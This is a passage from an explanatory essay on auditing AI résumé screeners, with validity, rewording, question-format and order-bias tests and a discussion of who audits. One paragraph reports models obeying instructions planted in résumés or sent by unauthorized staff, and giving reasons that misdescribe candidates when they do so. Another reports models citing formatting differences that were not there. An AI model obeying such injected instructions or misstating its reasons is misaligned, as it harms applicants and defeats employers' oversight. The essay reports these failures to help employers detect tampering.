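Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a more aggressive commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But tougher enforcement would mostly produce more audits with the same omissions.

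### Whether the selector prefers better candidates

A *validity test* checks whether the selector picks the better-qualified candidate. Impact ratios can't show this, because a selector that picked people at random would do very well on them, given enough applicants, and still be useless.

The difficulty is knowing who is better qualified. Past hiring decisions are a poor guide because the people who made them may have been wrong or biased. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided the problem by building pairs of résumés in which one candidate has everything the other has, plus something more:

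1. Take a real job advert and list its required and preferred qualifications.
2. Have a language model write a résumé that meets exactly the required ones.
3. Make a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding the same number of preferred ones.
4. Ask the selector to choose between the original and the new version, or to decline to choose.

The researchers tested nine language models using 186 adverts. The validity score is the share of pairs in which the model picked the stronger candidate, so declining to choose counts as a failure. Each range below covers two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

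| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

When Llama 3.3 70B failed, it declined to choose 94% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its failures. An employer could send undecided cases to a recruiter, so I think Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes are much worse, even though it scored higher on pairs that differed by one qualification.

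By the same reasoning, the best models did better than they appear to in the table. Claude failed on about 4% of all pairs and picked the weaker candidate in only 7% of those failures, or roughly 3 pairs in 1,000.

Validity fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real, anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

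Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of candidates with equal qualifications but different demographic signals, such as names or awards from professional associations. The models should have declined to choose, but most picked someone in more than 10% of pairs. Some cited "better formatting" as the reason, even though the formatting was much the same. When required to choose, the models picked white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

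A high validity score is necessary but not sufficient for a good selector. The test covers only pairs in which one candidate is better or equal on every count, while a recruiter's difficult cases usually involve a trade-off, such as more experience against a better degree. The test also doesn't check whether the job advert's requirements are justified. If the advert requires a degree the job doesn't need, a selector will score well by choosing people who have one.

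### Rewording the same résumé

A selector should also reach the same decision when a candidate describes the same qualifications differently. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 102 made-up candidates for 17 occupations. Each occupation had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates.

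The researchers prepared five versions of each résumé: the original in bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that software can produce when extracting text from a file. Automatic checks removed versions that had lost a fact or gained a skill. Six small open-weight models then scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job.

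Llama 3.1 8B had the highest validity, giving the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs. But its decision between two candidates changed in 29.6% of comparisons when the style of their résumés changed. Mistral 7B had a validity of 64.4%, and its decision changed in 41.4% of comparisons. Across the six models, the rate of changed decisions ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

These figures overstate how often one candidate overtook another, because a tie that became a narrow preference also counted as a change, and about a fifth of the pairs were between equally qualified candidates. A change could also correct a mistake. But the two résumés in each pair were in the same style. Real applicants write in different styles, which could affect their relative scores even more.

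Stability alone doesn't make a selector good. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed only 4–5% of their decisions, but their validity was below 50%. The models in this study were small and fairly old, so an operator should run the same test on its own selector instead of relying on these percentages. Jumbled layouts deserve particular attention because they caused the most changes in the one model for which Chen and Xiao broke down the results, and because candidates can't fix a problem that arises after they upload the file.

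### How the question affects the answer

A model's judgment depends on the form of the question as well as the wording of the résumé. Roy and colleagues built 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 jobs, 210 in all. One version had exactly the required qualifications, and the rest had one to three required qualifications removed or preferred ones added. Four models judged each résumé 20 times in each question format. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which removing one required qualification made the average judgment worse. The numbers in brackets are for removing three.

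| Model | Shortlist or reject | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 (5) | 9 (10) | 12 (13) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 (12) | 13 (14) | 11 (14) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 (2) | 6 (10) | 11 (14) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 (11) | 11 (13) | 14 (14) |

Nemotron's shortlisting decisions hardly changed even when three required qualifications were missing, but its scores out of 100 fell for every job. This test favors finer scales, though, because it counts a drop of half a point the same as a drop of 30 points. The scores show that a model responds to qualifications, but not that it responds strongly enough.

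Using scores requires somebody to choose a pass mark. Roy and colleagues found that the pass mark that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that switched models but kept a pass mark of 60 could unintentionally become much stricter or more lenient.

Asking a model to compare candidates directly causes a different problem, because the order of the résumés affects its choice. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. An employer could run each comparison in both orders and send the pair to a recruiter if the answers disagree.

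While testing attempts to influence the result through requests from staff or text inside a résumé, the researchers also checked whether the models' reasons matched their decisions and the résumés. The models sometimes followed instructions from people who had no authority to give them, and safeguards reduced this but didn't eliminate it. The reasons showed a new problem in only 8 (0.4%) of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, but in all 93 cases where the attempt succeeded. The second result is almost inevitable, because a model that shortlists an unqualified candidate usually has to misdescribe the candidate or contradict itself. Checking reasons against the résumé could therefore help an employer catch tampering.

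### Who carries out the audit

Auditors' access limits what they can find, and the people with the most access often have an interest in the result.

| Auditor | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own staff | The model, real applications and often their outcomes | They work for the company selling the product |
| Outside firm that the vendor or employer pays | Whatever data the client supplies | It depends on the client for data and future work |
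| Researcher with no ties to either | Test applications, if the system is open to them | They rarely see real applicants or the employer's settings |

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared the vendor Eightfold's Match Score with general language models on about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate and a job. Inside access allowed the test to use records of who had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job, but the results call for caution because Eightfold was testing its own product. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Match Score ranked the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. Its lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for the best of the language models.

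No outsider could have run this test without Eightfold's data. But the data came from the company's own bias audit, so recruiters may have seen Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview. If so, the score was predicting decisions it had partly influenced. The comparison also counted everyone at or above the median as selected, which was more than half of the candidates and probably far more than most employers would interview.

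Under Local Law 144, DCWP doesn't count an auditor as independent if they work for the employer or vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But a vendor can still commission the audit, and there is no official list of approved auditors, so vendors can choose lenient auditors. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that marked tools as having "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

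Independent researchers avoid that conflict of interest, and methods like Castleman's let them build tests without private data. But they would usually be testing a general language model, not the version an employer has set up with its own instructions and pass mark. The best arrangement is probably for employers to give outsiders access to the configured system and to stored records of real decisions, and to let them publish whatever they find. Bommasani's team could find the problems in individual pymetrics positions only because it had that kind of data.

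### When a passed audit expires

Local Law 144 lets employers rely on an audit for a year, but the audit's results can go out of date the next day. Roy and colleagues point out that a change to the model, the instructions, the form of the judgment or the screening rules can alter the behaviour the auditor tested. An employer also needs new impact ratios if it starts using the tool for a different job, attracts a different mix of applicants, or raises its pass mark, even when the scores themselves stay the same.

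A fixed set of test applications makes many of these checks easy to repeat. The operator can run the set before and after each change, and investigate if decisions shift. This needn't cost much. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that a language model could assess 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs for about $0.80 to $21, depending on the model. The operator should also add new test cases from time to time, because a developer may have trained a later model on the old ones.

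The operator may not hear about every change, so it should also run the tests on a regular schedule and ask for a contract that requires notice of updates.
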